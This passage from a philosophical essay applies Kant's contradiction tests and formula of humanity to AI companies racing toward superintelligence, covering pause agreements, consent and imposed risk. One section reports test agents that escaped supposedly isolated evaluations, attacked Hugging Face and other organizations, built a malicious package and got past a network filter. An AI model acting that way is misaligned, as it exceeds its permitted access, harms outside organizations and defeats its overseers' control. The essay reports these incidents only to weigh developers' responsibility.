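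The natural reply is to put other people's conduct into the maxim, so that it permits violence only in defense against violence. Parfit saw that people could exploit this. A person could adopt the maxim of doing his duty unless somebody else fails to, and then doing whatever he likes. If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would fail, so he could will it as a law. But in the actual world somebody failed long ago, so the maxim lets him do as he pleases. We could prevent this by requiring that a person be able to will his maxim whether everyone acts on it or only some people do. This maxim would not meet that requirement, because a single wrongdoer would release everyone else from every duty.

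Alexander reaches the same difficulty by asking whether Ukraine should abolish its military. If every country did so, war would end and governments could spend their military budgets on something else, but if Ukraine alone did so, it would be a disaster. Most moral decisions are unilateral, so he wonders what is left of the instruction to act as if one's maxim would become a general law.

Kant's test lets Ukraine keep a defensive army, because it applies to the maxim we are actually acting on and does not require us to act on whichever maxim would be best if everyone followed it. Ukraine's maxim is something like "To avoid conquest, I will keep an army that can repel an attack." If every country did this, all of them would be hard to conquer, so the maxim passes. A maxim of keeping a stronger army than one's neighbors is much more doubtful, because each country's new soldiers offset its neighbors'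 new soldiers. The careful-lead maxim resembles the second maxim, because a developer's lead shrinks by as much as its rivals gain.

Alexander instead changes the rule, first to "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". This version would condemn a country that built an army when no other country had or planned one, but it would let Ukraine keep its army. He acknowledges, however, that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has stopped functioning. For example, he does not think the several attempts to assassinate Donald Trump give Republicans a right to retaliate in kind. He is also unhappy that the rule would let him spread mild misinformation on his blog for a good cause, since many others already do.

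His second revision forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that anyone who kept it would be cooperating while an enemy took advantage of him. This still protects Ukraine, and it forbids the misinformation, because other bloggers' falsehoods are not aimed at him and do not doom him to lose. If he learned that he was losing a tenth of his subscribers to less honest bloggers, he would still tell the truth, but he does not know how large a loss would change his mind, or whether any should.

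He then applies the rule to the two camps in the AI safety movement. There are now many AI companies, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so he considers any norm against supporting them "pretty thoroughly broken". He also sees nobody who is holding back from supporting the least responsible companies and would be betrayed if others supported the most responsible ones. He concludes that the rule does not forbid supporting the more responsible companies or running the mass political campaigns that the other camp may need, although he worries that these campaigns could become dishonest or attract violent people.

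A rule of this kind permits every developer except perhaps the first. Each company that joins the race weakens the norm against racing, which gives the next one a better excuse. Alexander's example of assassination shows that he would resist this reasoning elsewhere, and it is unclear why the norm against assassination survives a few attempts if a few companies are enough to destroy the norm against racing. His best answer is that AI companies now operate openly on a vast scale, whereas states still punish assassins.

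### The less brutal guard

Alexander was troubled by a case from a Twitter poll in which you could take a job as a concentration camp guard and expect to get away with being only 90 percent as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would be slightly better off, and the norm against running such camps has already broken down, so his rule seems to permit you to take the job. He thinks that to refuse, you would have to act as if everyone followed your rule even though you know they don't, and he cannot see why the same reasoning wouldn't require Ukraine to disarm.

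Kant's first test also fails to rule out the camp guard's maxim, "Since a more brutal guard will otherwise take this post, I will take it, so that the prisoners suffer less." If everyone who would be less brutal did the same, the camps would have gentler guards, and his purpose would succeed. The second test gives a stronger objection, because he would be willing a law that keeps the camps staffed, and he could end up a prisoner in one himself.

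But refusing the job does not commit anyone to disarming Ukraine. A soldier who defends Ukraine uses force against an invader, while the guard uses it against prisoners who have attacked nobody. Other people's wrongdoing can permit us to resist them without permitting us to join in wronging their victims. A founder who races is in between, because he imposes a risk on people who have done nothing to provoke it, but may harm nobody if his precautions work. How much that difference from the guard matters depends on what he owes to the people he puts at risk, which is a question for the formula of humanity.

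### Whether the bar depends on what the founder believes

Alexander treats the bar as the same line for everybody. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* replies that nobody would object to working for a company that used AI to help puppies, so the supposed bar must rest on a belief that the company could cause extreme harm. Only someone who has that belief can violate the bar. If a person sincerely thinks his company is safe, his critics should tell him he is mistaken instead of accusing him of crossing a moral line. Otherwise, the argument goes, the bar is just a disguised judgment about consequences.

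One commenter objected that the whole point of such rules is to override people's own conclusions, so they have to apply to people with different beliefs. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" could not hold a community together if it came with a list of conditions. The reply was that people already understand this rule as forbidding murder, which requires intent, since nobody thinks it bars driving because a driver might kill someone.

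This answer is convincing about killing, and it does not excuse everyone who is sincere. For the bar to apply, a person must believe that his action has the dangerous feature, but he need not believe that the action is wrong. An assassin who thinks his victim deserves to die still knows that he is killing someone. Similarly, a founder who holds the careful-lead maxim cares who leads because he thinks the technology could be catastrophic, so the bar applies to him even if he is convinced that his company makes a catastrophe less likely.

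The prohibition would not apply to a founder who considers the danger a fantasy, so it falls on the people who worry most. That is awkward, but a Kantian can still examine how the founder came to his opinion. If he avoided the evidence because it might have cost him his business, he acted on a maxim of ignoring dangers when learning about them would be expensive. He could hardly want the makers of his medicines and aircraft to follow that maxim.

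### Holding back if others do

Most public calls for a pause have asked everyone to stop together. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Neither text commits a signatory to stop alone. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded the AI company xAI the same year.

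People who call for a common pause while continuing to race may have a maxim such as "I will hold back if my rivals do, so that nobody gains by being reckless." This conditional maxim avoids the usual objection that a country or company that stops alone lets its competitors win. It also answers the ideal world objection, because it covers what to do when others don't comply.

Suppose every developer adopted the maxim of holding back if the others do. The maxim would achieve its purpose if they all held back, but they could also all follow it while racing, each waiting for another to slow down first. The maxim therefore has to include a first step, such as publishing the conditions under which the developer will stop, naming a date and letting outsiders check.

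One of Kant's principles supports this version. Besides condemning maxims that cannot be made public, Kant says that maxims which need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics, because they work only by removing mistrust. A developer's willingness to stop if others stop cannot influence them while it stays private. Stating it publicly and letting others verify it gives them a reason to stop too.

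*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when such a promise would hold between two states that care only about their own interests. In its model, each state either pauses or races toward superintelligence, and racing has an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. The paper finds four situations, and the last column of the table applies the conditional maxim to each.

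| Situation | What self-interest recommends | Effect of promising to pause if the other side does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The promise is unnecessary |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | The promise works if each can verify the other's pause |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard breaks the promise, and the leader does better to stay paused |
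| Preemption | Both race | Each is tempted to break the promise |

Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level, which is also when a careful developer has the least time for precautions. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner gains less or if both sides are moderately unsure that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues argue that growing fear of losing control is making a pause more plausible. Their paper is a preprint, and its model, with two players and two choices, leaves out much of the actual race. Still, the Subversion case shows a flaw in the conditional maxim of holding back only if rivals do. A leader who is far enough ahead should keep taking precautions even if the laggard races, but a leader following this maxim would start racing again.

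The maxim also leaves open what a developer may do if its rivals refuse to hold back. If the developer may then race at full speed, the maxim becomes a version of Parfit's trick, a promise to behave well that lapses at the first sign of bad behavior. If every developer instead went no faster than its fastest rival, none would be the first to speed up, and the pace would not rise. This policy is closer to keeping an army that can repel an attack than to keeping one that has to be the strongest. But it would not slow the pace, and a developer that overestimated a rival's progress could mistakenly cause everyone to speed up.

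Matching the others could therefore be only a temporary measure. Kant's condition for keeping an army would apply, so the developer would have to be working toward the day when it could stop. Evidence of this would include publishing its terms for stopping, admitting inspectors, and asking for laws that would bind it. If a founder had said for years that he would stop when the others did but had done none of these things, his rivals would have no reason to believe him and could go on saying the same about themselves.

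## Treating people as ends: what the formula of humanity adds

In Kant's contradiction tests, a founder asks whether a universal law would defeat his own purposes. Other people's deaths affect the verdict only if he might be among the dead or needs the others alive. Kant's formula of humanity, also in the *Groundwork*, is directly about how we treat people. It tells each of us to use the humanity in any person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means".

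Kant uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to set ends for oneself and to act on rational principles. The formula allows people to use each other in some ways. A waiter, for example, uses his customers to earn tips and they use him to get dinner, and neither wrongs the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humanity is first a limit, something we must not act against while pursuing other ends, just as a person's wish to stay alive keeps him from picking fights with mobsters. Humanity is also something to further, as someone who wants to be a pianist furthers that end by practicing. The limit is a source of perfect duties, and the demand to further humanity is a source of imperfect ones. Kant's borrower, who falsely promises to repay a loan, violates a perfect duty because he uses the lender merely as a means. The prosperous man who helps nobody violates an imperfect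 duty because he fails to treat people as ends, even though he uses no one.

Killing for revenge is a hard case for the first contradiction test but easy to condemn under the formula of humanity, because the verdict does not depend on whether the killer would get what he wants. Some commentators hold that all Kant's formulas yield the same duties. If so, the formula of humanity could only confirm the verdicts of the contradiction tests. Korsgaard thinks it is stricter. In her view, anyone who violates the formula of universal law also violates the formula of humanity, because he treats his own reasons as weightier than other people's identical reasons. But a maxim can pass the contradiction tests and still violate the formula of humanity.

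### Possible assent

Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower does to him. Korsgaard takes "cannot" strictly, so on her reading it does not matter whether the lender minds. If a man steals a watch that its owner was planning to give him, the owner may be glad the man has it, but the thief has still used the owner merely as a means.

Suppose the lender sees through the false promise and wants the borrower to have the money anyway. If he says so and hands it over, he is making a gift. If he hands it over without a word, he is only pretending to accept the promise, because he cannot accept a promise he knows is false.

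Korsgaard concludes that a person can assent to an action only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. To test an action, we imagine that the other person knows what is happening and could stop it. If the action could then no longer be what it was meant to be, it depends "for its nature and efficacy" on her ignorance or powerlessness, and it fails. Lying fails because it requires the other person's ignorance, and robbery fails because it requires an owner who is powerless to keep her property. Korsgaard also requires that people be able to choose the ends they contribute to. A lender deceived by a false promise to repay thinks he is letting the borrower have the money for a while, so he never gets to decide whether the borrower should keep it.

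Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, objects that this criterion permits too much. Suppose a surgeon takes a healthy man's organs to save five patients. A radical altruist could knowingly agree to the same action, so the nature of the action does not rule out the man's assent. Yet if he has not agreed, the surgeon is plainly using him merely as a means. Korsgaard could answer that a surgeon who operates in secret succeeds only because the man does not know. But then the verdict depends on what he would have said, while Korsgaard wanted it to depend only on whether he could assent.

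Parfit distinguishes Korsgaard's reading of "cannot possibly consent" from one that forbids treating people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. Kleingeld reports that, according to Parfit, this second reading permits pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five people, because the man could rationally agree to die for them. Kleingeld finds no support for this in Kant, who never says that we may kill or steal whenever the victim could rationally agree. The reading would also let an AI founder expose many people to a small risk of death without asking them, because they could rationally accept that risk in return for a good chance of a cure for cancer.

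### Whether one must first use a person

On Kleingeld's account, a person uses someone merely as a means if she uses him for her ends without making this depend, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent. This requires that he actually consent, not merely that he could. A dictator who experiments only on willing victims because that restriction amuses her still uses them merely as means, since she does not adopt the restriction as a matter of moral principle. The same would be true of a company that asks permission only where a court would punish it for not asking.

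Kleingeld's account applies only to people one uses. Someone who lets a stranger drown wrongs him but does not use him. Kleingeld thinks English translations have obscured this by having Kant forbid "treating" people merely as means, when his verb is "use". Whether someone is using another person depends on the reasoning of the one who acts. Suppose a woman at a music festival sits on what she thinks is a large bag but is actually a man in a drunken coma. To an onlooker, she appears to be using him as a seat, but on Kleingeld's account she is not.

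Other accounts also ask first whether a person is used, though they disagree about what makes using someone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives Samuel Kerstein's definition, on which we use a person if we do something to or with her to achieve an end and intend her presence or participation to help achieve it. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will die, does not use the bystanders either.

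On Parfit's rough definition, we use someone merely as a means if we use him and also regard him as a tool whose well-being and moral claims we ignore. A gangster who regards a barista this way uses her merely as a means when he buys coffee, though he does nothing wrong by buying it. Fahmy's *Never Merely as a Means* (2022) instead tests whether the use violates a duty owed to the person. This test is sensible, but it doesn't help us find out what duties developers have.

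### Investors, users and employees

A founder who tells an investor that an AI system has passed its safety tests, when nobody has run them, deceives her much as Kant's borrower deceives his lender. She thinks she is paying for a safe product, so she cannot assent to what he is really doing. He uses her merely as a means, even if she would have invested anyway. The same is true of a hospital that buys the system because it believes him.

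Lies about safety already fail the contradiction tests, but Korsgaard's standard also covers true statements. She counts it as wrong to choose what to emphasize in order to get the reaction one wants. A company that advertises its system's coding scores but mentions a worrying test result only in the appendix of a long report would fail this standard. Most advertising would too, but selective emphasis is more serious when it hides a danger to people who rely on the system.

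An investor who knows the risks and invests anyway has no complaint if she loses her money. But she has agreed only to risk her own money, and her consent does not cover the risks her neighbors face.

Employees also consent to their use, normally by signing a contract. Kant told his students that a servant under contract "must also will it". Kleingeld stresses that approving of the employer's maxim is not enough, since a person may admire a company and still prefer to work elsewhere. An engineer who knows what a company is building, has other offers and takes the job is not a mere means. Her position is different if the founder recruited her by falsely claiming to care about safety, because she never had the chance to choose the end she is working for.

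Poor workers' consent raises a further problem. Suppose a company pays a woman a few dollars an hour to sort violent images for training data, and she accepts because she has no other way to feed her family. *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024) holds that a sweatshop owner who deliberately exploits such need does not obtain genuine consent, though Kleingeld grants that this is open to debate. Kleingeld also holds that we must not ask people to agree to things they ought not to do, and that their agreement would not relieve us of responsibility. If racing is wrong, then, a founder cannot justify it by the fact that every employee volunteered.

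### People whose work became training data

Developers train their systems on enormous quantities of text and images, most of whose makers never expected this. It is unclear whether copying a woman's essays into a training set counts as using her. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether using a person's cells, or information about her social media activity, amounts to using her. If so, according to the entry, the constraint would extend to technology companies.

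On Kleingeld's view of theft, a thief who takes a bag uses its owner, because a person's property is closely connected to the person. A developer who took, without permission, essays that belonged to the writer would therefore use her merely as a means. Whether this applies to training depends on what exactly belongs to her. A student who learns to write by reading the essays has stolen nothing, and developers say that training is more like reading than copying.

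Kerstein's example of lost hikers shows why a bare consent requirement is too strict. The young men spot an experienced hiker on a mountain and secretly follow him down, too embarrassed to ask for help. They use his knowledge, and by hiding they prevent him from choosing whether to guide them, yet it seems harsh to say that they wrong him. Lina Papadaki amends the requirement so that they wrong him only if he has a right to make that choice. Writers could reply that they have such a right, since a book takes years of work and copyright gives its author some control over copies, whereas a hiker has no right to stop others from walking behind him.

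It also matters what people agreed to when they shared their work. The review of Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews singles out his discussion of tissue that donors gave for medical research and that scientists then used for other purposes. Someone who posted photographs for her friends is in a similar position if a developer uses them to train an image generator. The case against developers is strongest when they use private messages or work whose creators refused permission, and weakest when they use text that its author published for anyone to use. A developer who sought permission and honored refusals would avoid this objection but would have less data.

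### When test agents broke into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Also in July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

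The organizations could not assent to the tests, because they did not know about them and had no say in them. But if the tests were meant to be sealed off, the developers did not use the organizations, because they were not relying on Hugging Face for anything when they planned the tests. In the same way, the woman at the festival was not relying on having a man to sit on.

Kleingeld discusses a similar case, which the philosopher Oliver Sensen raised as an objection. Chemicals from a mine poison a neighbor's well. If the mine's owner deliberately dumped them on her land for convenience, he used her merely as a means. If he was negligent, he did not use her but still violated the formula, because he failed to treat her as an end. If it was an accident he could not have foreseen, he may have done nothing wrong. The harm to the well is the same in each case, so to judge him we have to know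 what he knew and what maxim he was acting on.

Whether the developers wronged these organizations therefore depends on how careful they were. A company may be unlucky the first time its agents escape, but after that it knows they can. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run in September after finding that an agent had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. We would expect the same of a mine owner who had just learned about the well. If a developer deliberately let its agents loose on real companies because real targets make better tests, it would be using those companies' owners merely as means.

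### Suppose everyone had a veto

The table compares the four groups by what a developer's plan needs from each of them.

| Group | What the plan needs from them | When the developer uses them merely as means |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and users | Money | When he misleads them about the risk |
| Employees | Labor | When he misleads them about the purpose or exploits desperate need |
| People whose work became training data | Their texts and images | When he takes what is theirs to withhold |
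| The public exposed to a catastrophe | Nothing | Apparently never |

The danger to the public is a side effect of the founder's plan. If everyone outside the industry lived on another planet, beyond the reach of any AI system, he would lose customers, but their safety would not hinder the plan. On Kleingeld's, Kerstein's and Parfit's accounts, he does not use these people by endangering them, so he cannot be using them merely as means.

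Korsgaard's criterion might still apply to them, because it concerns whether a person can assent to a way of acting. She does not apply it to risk, so this argument extends her view. Suppose that everyone in the world knew about the danger and had a veto over the race. A false promise or a robbery could not go ahead under those conditions. The race could, because if nobody used the veto, the companies would train the same systems at the same speed. Racing does not inherently depend on anyone's ignorance or powerlessness.

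It may depend on them to be effective, since somebody among eight billion people would surely use the veto. But somebody would also veto any new airport, and a patient hoping for a cure might veto a ban on AI research. If one person's veto were enough to make an action fail, we could do almost nothing that affects many people, and we could not decide to do nothing either. The argument also relies on what people would choose, which is the weakness in Korsgaard's possible reply about the surgeon.

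A shared veto is more reasonable. If well-informed voters could stop the race through their legislatures and chose not to, the race would not depend on their powerlessness. Citizens of democracies already have some of this power, but a farmer in Kenya has none over a company in California. A founder who publishes the evidence and argues openly against regulation leaves voters free to overrule him. If he hides alarming test results to keep them from overruling him, his plan depends on their ignorance and fails Korsgaard's test, even though the public gives him nothing.

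### Whether the other half fills the gap

The formula also requires us to treat people as ends, which seems a better basis for the public's complaint. In reply to the philosopher Irina Schumski, Kleingeld discusses a man who speeds for fun. He does not use the pedestrians he endangers, yet nobody thinks he may speed now and then. Kleingeld answers that he violates the formula by acting on an impermissible maxim, which we never have latitude to do. He disregards the pedestrians, just as a founder disregards everyone if he runs a serious risk of killing them in order to profit.

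*The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022) raises a problem for Kleingeld's reading. Kant's verb "use" governs both halves of the formula, so if we take it literally in one half, we should take it literally in the other. But then we would owe nothing to people we are not using, including the drowning stranger. The paper proposes that we must never use people merely as means and must always *treat* them as ends. The draft paper *Blind Spots* also prefers the word "treating", and notes that most of the literature has focused on the wrong of using people.

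This change departs from Kant's wording, but it lets the formula protect the public. Kant's example supports it, since he condemns the prosperous man for neglecting people he has no use for. Kleingeld also grants that "treating" may be the right word for our attitude toward people as ends.

The formula of humanity also gives a better account of what is wrong. The second contradiction test had trouble with a man who had a month to live and no interest in posterity, because a later catastrophe would defeat none of his purposes. Under the formula of humanity, he acts wrongly because he destroys other people's ability to pursue theirs. This judgment doesn't require imagining a world in which everyone acts as he does, and it applies even if only one company in the world is dangerous. But the formula does not answer Jonas, because people who will never exist have no humanity for us to respect.

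### Roads, aircraft and vaccines

Every driver endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it, and aircraft endanger people in the houses they fly over. The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child and, very rarely, paralyze someone else. If endangering people without their consent always meant failing to treat them as ends, the objection against AI developers would also make driving, flying and oral polio vaccination wrong.

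Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to have risks imposed on us would drastically restrict what anyone could do, but that an ethics based on rights cannot treat such risks as insignificant. McCarthy holds in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that we may impose some risks only with the other person's consent and others without it, and that in at least some cases we must compensate those we harm. A critic of the AI race has to explain why its risks require consent. Drawing the line at some percentage of risk would again be arbitrary, but driving differs from the race in other ways.

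Drivers impose similar risks on one another, and even people who never drive benefit from driving, since their food comes by truck. But only a few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, and the billions of people they endanger pose no comparable danger to them. The founder may say that he shares the risk because he would die too, but unlike everyone else, he chose it and can stop contributing to it.

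Shared benefit is a better defense of the founder. Most people exposed to the polio vaccine's rare harms are also safer because of it, and AI may bring cures to people who never heard of the company that built it. But people can reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth the danger. A dying man may want the cure as soon as possible, whatever the risk, while a healthy woman of twenty may prefer to wait thirty years for a safer system. If the founder settles the matter by his own estimate of what is good for them, he comes close to the rational-consent reading, on which he never has to ask them. Kleingeld says Kant's formula forbids tricking even an egoist into contributing to a good cause.

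When people disagree like this, they can decide together, as they do for driving and flying. Legislatures set speed limits, regulators certify aircraft, and a pedestrian who thinks the limit is too high can campaign to lower it. This is close to Kant's view of political freedom. Kleingeld explains that citizens of Kant's ideal republic are free because they live under laws they have consented to, and that a state's coercion rests partly on that consent. A driver who keeps to the speed limit, unlike one who speeds for fun, can therefore tell a pedestrian that their community has chosen the risk.

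AI developers may reply that their work is legal and that legislatures know about it. This matters somewhat, but a government that has not yet acted has not necessarily approved the risk. The situation is similar to aviation before anyone certified aircraft, except that an early airplane could kill only the people near it. A national law would not be enough either, since Americans cannot consent on behalf of Kenyans. And the developers could not compensate anybody for human extinction, so they could not meet one of McCarthy's conditions for tolerating imposed risks.

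The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for something like this authorization, which is a Kantian requirement whether or not the signatories had Kant in mind. It calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with both scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in", so experts could not go ahead just because they were sure of their system.

But "buy-in" is vague. A poll shows only what people think when they are asked, and a company with a large advertising budget could create uninformed support. A majority might also vote to impose a danger on a minority that opposes it. Majorities do this with roads and airports too, but the minority can still try to change the law later, which nobody could do after a catastrophe.

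The dying man can also object that a prohibition settles his fate without his consent. His complaint deserves an answer, and a democratic decision would at least count his vote. But under the formula, his complaint differs from that of the people endangered by racing. The duty to help him is imperfect and leaves some choice about how to help, whereas those who race endanger people who are otherwise in no danger from them. Refusing to build a safe system that could cure him would be much harder to defend.

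### Deciding for everyone else

A founder who holds the careful-lead maxim races because he wants people to survive, so he can say that he treats them as ends and has nothing in common with the man who speeds for fun. He resembles a passerby who gives first aid to an unconscious jogger. Kleingeld thinks the passerby may presume the jogger's consent, unless there is some sign that she would refuse, because most people who collapse want to go on living.

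Unlike someone who is unconscious, the public can be asked for its consent. Sensen describes a quick thinker who moves other people's bodies around without asking, for his own purposes, and happens to benefit them. Kleingeld replies that the quick thinker should have asked, since Sensen doesn't say there was no time. AI founders have had years to ask. They can't hold a worldwide referendum, but they can publish what they know, support laws that could stop them, and respect the public's answer if it goes against them.

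Korsgaard explains why a founder's good intentions are not enough. Every rational being has a right "to have a share in determining the destiny of things", so we may not take a decision out of other people's hands because we think they will decide badly. We may only try to persuade them. She says that a liar, by refusing to share the decision with others, becomes responsible for the results, even if they were bad luck. The same seems true of a founder who decides by himself what risks the world will take. If his system causes the catastrophe, he can't shift the blame to a rival who might have done worse.

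Some philosophers believe the formula should yield when the stakes are high enough. The encyclopedia entry mentions using one person, without asking her, to save a million from a nuclear war, which some consider permissible. A founder might say he is protecting billions. But in the nuclear war case, one person suffers to save others, and her refusal would leave the million to die. The people the founder endangers are the same people he hopes to save, so he should give great weight to what they think of the trade-off.

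His best reply is that the danger exists whatever he does, and that he is only replacing a larger risk with a smaller one. If he is right, and there is no time to ask, the comparison with the jogger becomes much stronger. But he must actually be reducing the danger, and racing against other careful companies can increase it.

Under the formula of humanity, the founder of a careful company may be wronging the public by deciding how much danger they should live with, even when the company is far enough ahead for the careful-lead maxim to pass the contradiction tests. This assumes that he could seek the public's authorization and does not. A founder who raced only within limits the public had set, and who would stop if the public told him to, would avoid this objection, but he would be acting on an amended maxim.

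### Profit and the engineer's excuse

The formula of humanity also condemns more than the contradiction tests do when a founder acts for profit. Those tests condemn the profit maxim only on the assumption that a universal race would end in catastrophe, or at least destroy everyone's security. The formula condemns it if the founder's own company imposes a serious danger that the public has not authorized, regardless of how many others race or when the catastrophe comes. It also condemns a company that skips safety tests only to save money, which the first contradiction test permitted, because the company puts its savings ahead of other people's lives. It does not condemn making harmless products, even when a company makes them only for profit.

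The no-difference maxim is harder to judge. The engineer deceives nobody, consents to her own job and doesn't use the public. If she did use the public, it would be no excuse that someone else would have done so anyway. A pickpocket who robs a man because another thief is about to rob him still uses his victim merely as a means. But the engineer only contributes to a danger, and by her own account the danger would be just as great without her, so it is difficult to say whose ends she fails to further by taking the job.

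A critic can still argue that humanity is a limit, which we must not act against even when somebody else certainly will. On this view, a researcher who helps endanger people without authorization does wrong by taking part. This seems right if the wrong is plain and the person's part in it is large, as when a chemist mixes poison for a murderer who could easily have hired another. It is less convincing for a programmer who maintains the payroll system. The second contradiction test condemns the no-difference maxim only if everyone's joining would end in catastrophe. The formula of humanity can condemn it at a lower level of danger, but only if taking part in a wrong is itself wrong when refusing would protect nobody. A researcher's employer cannot use the no-difference excuse if the work would stop without him.
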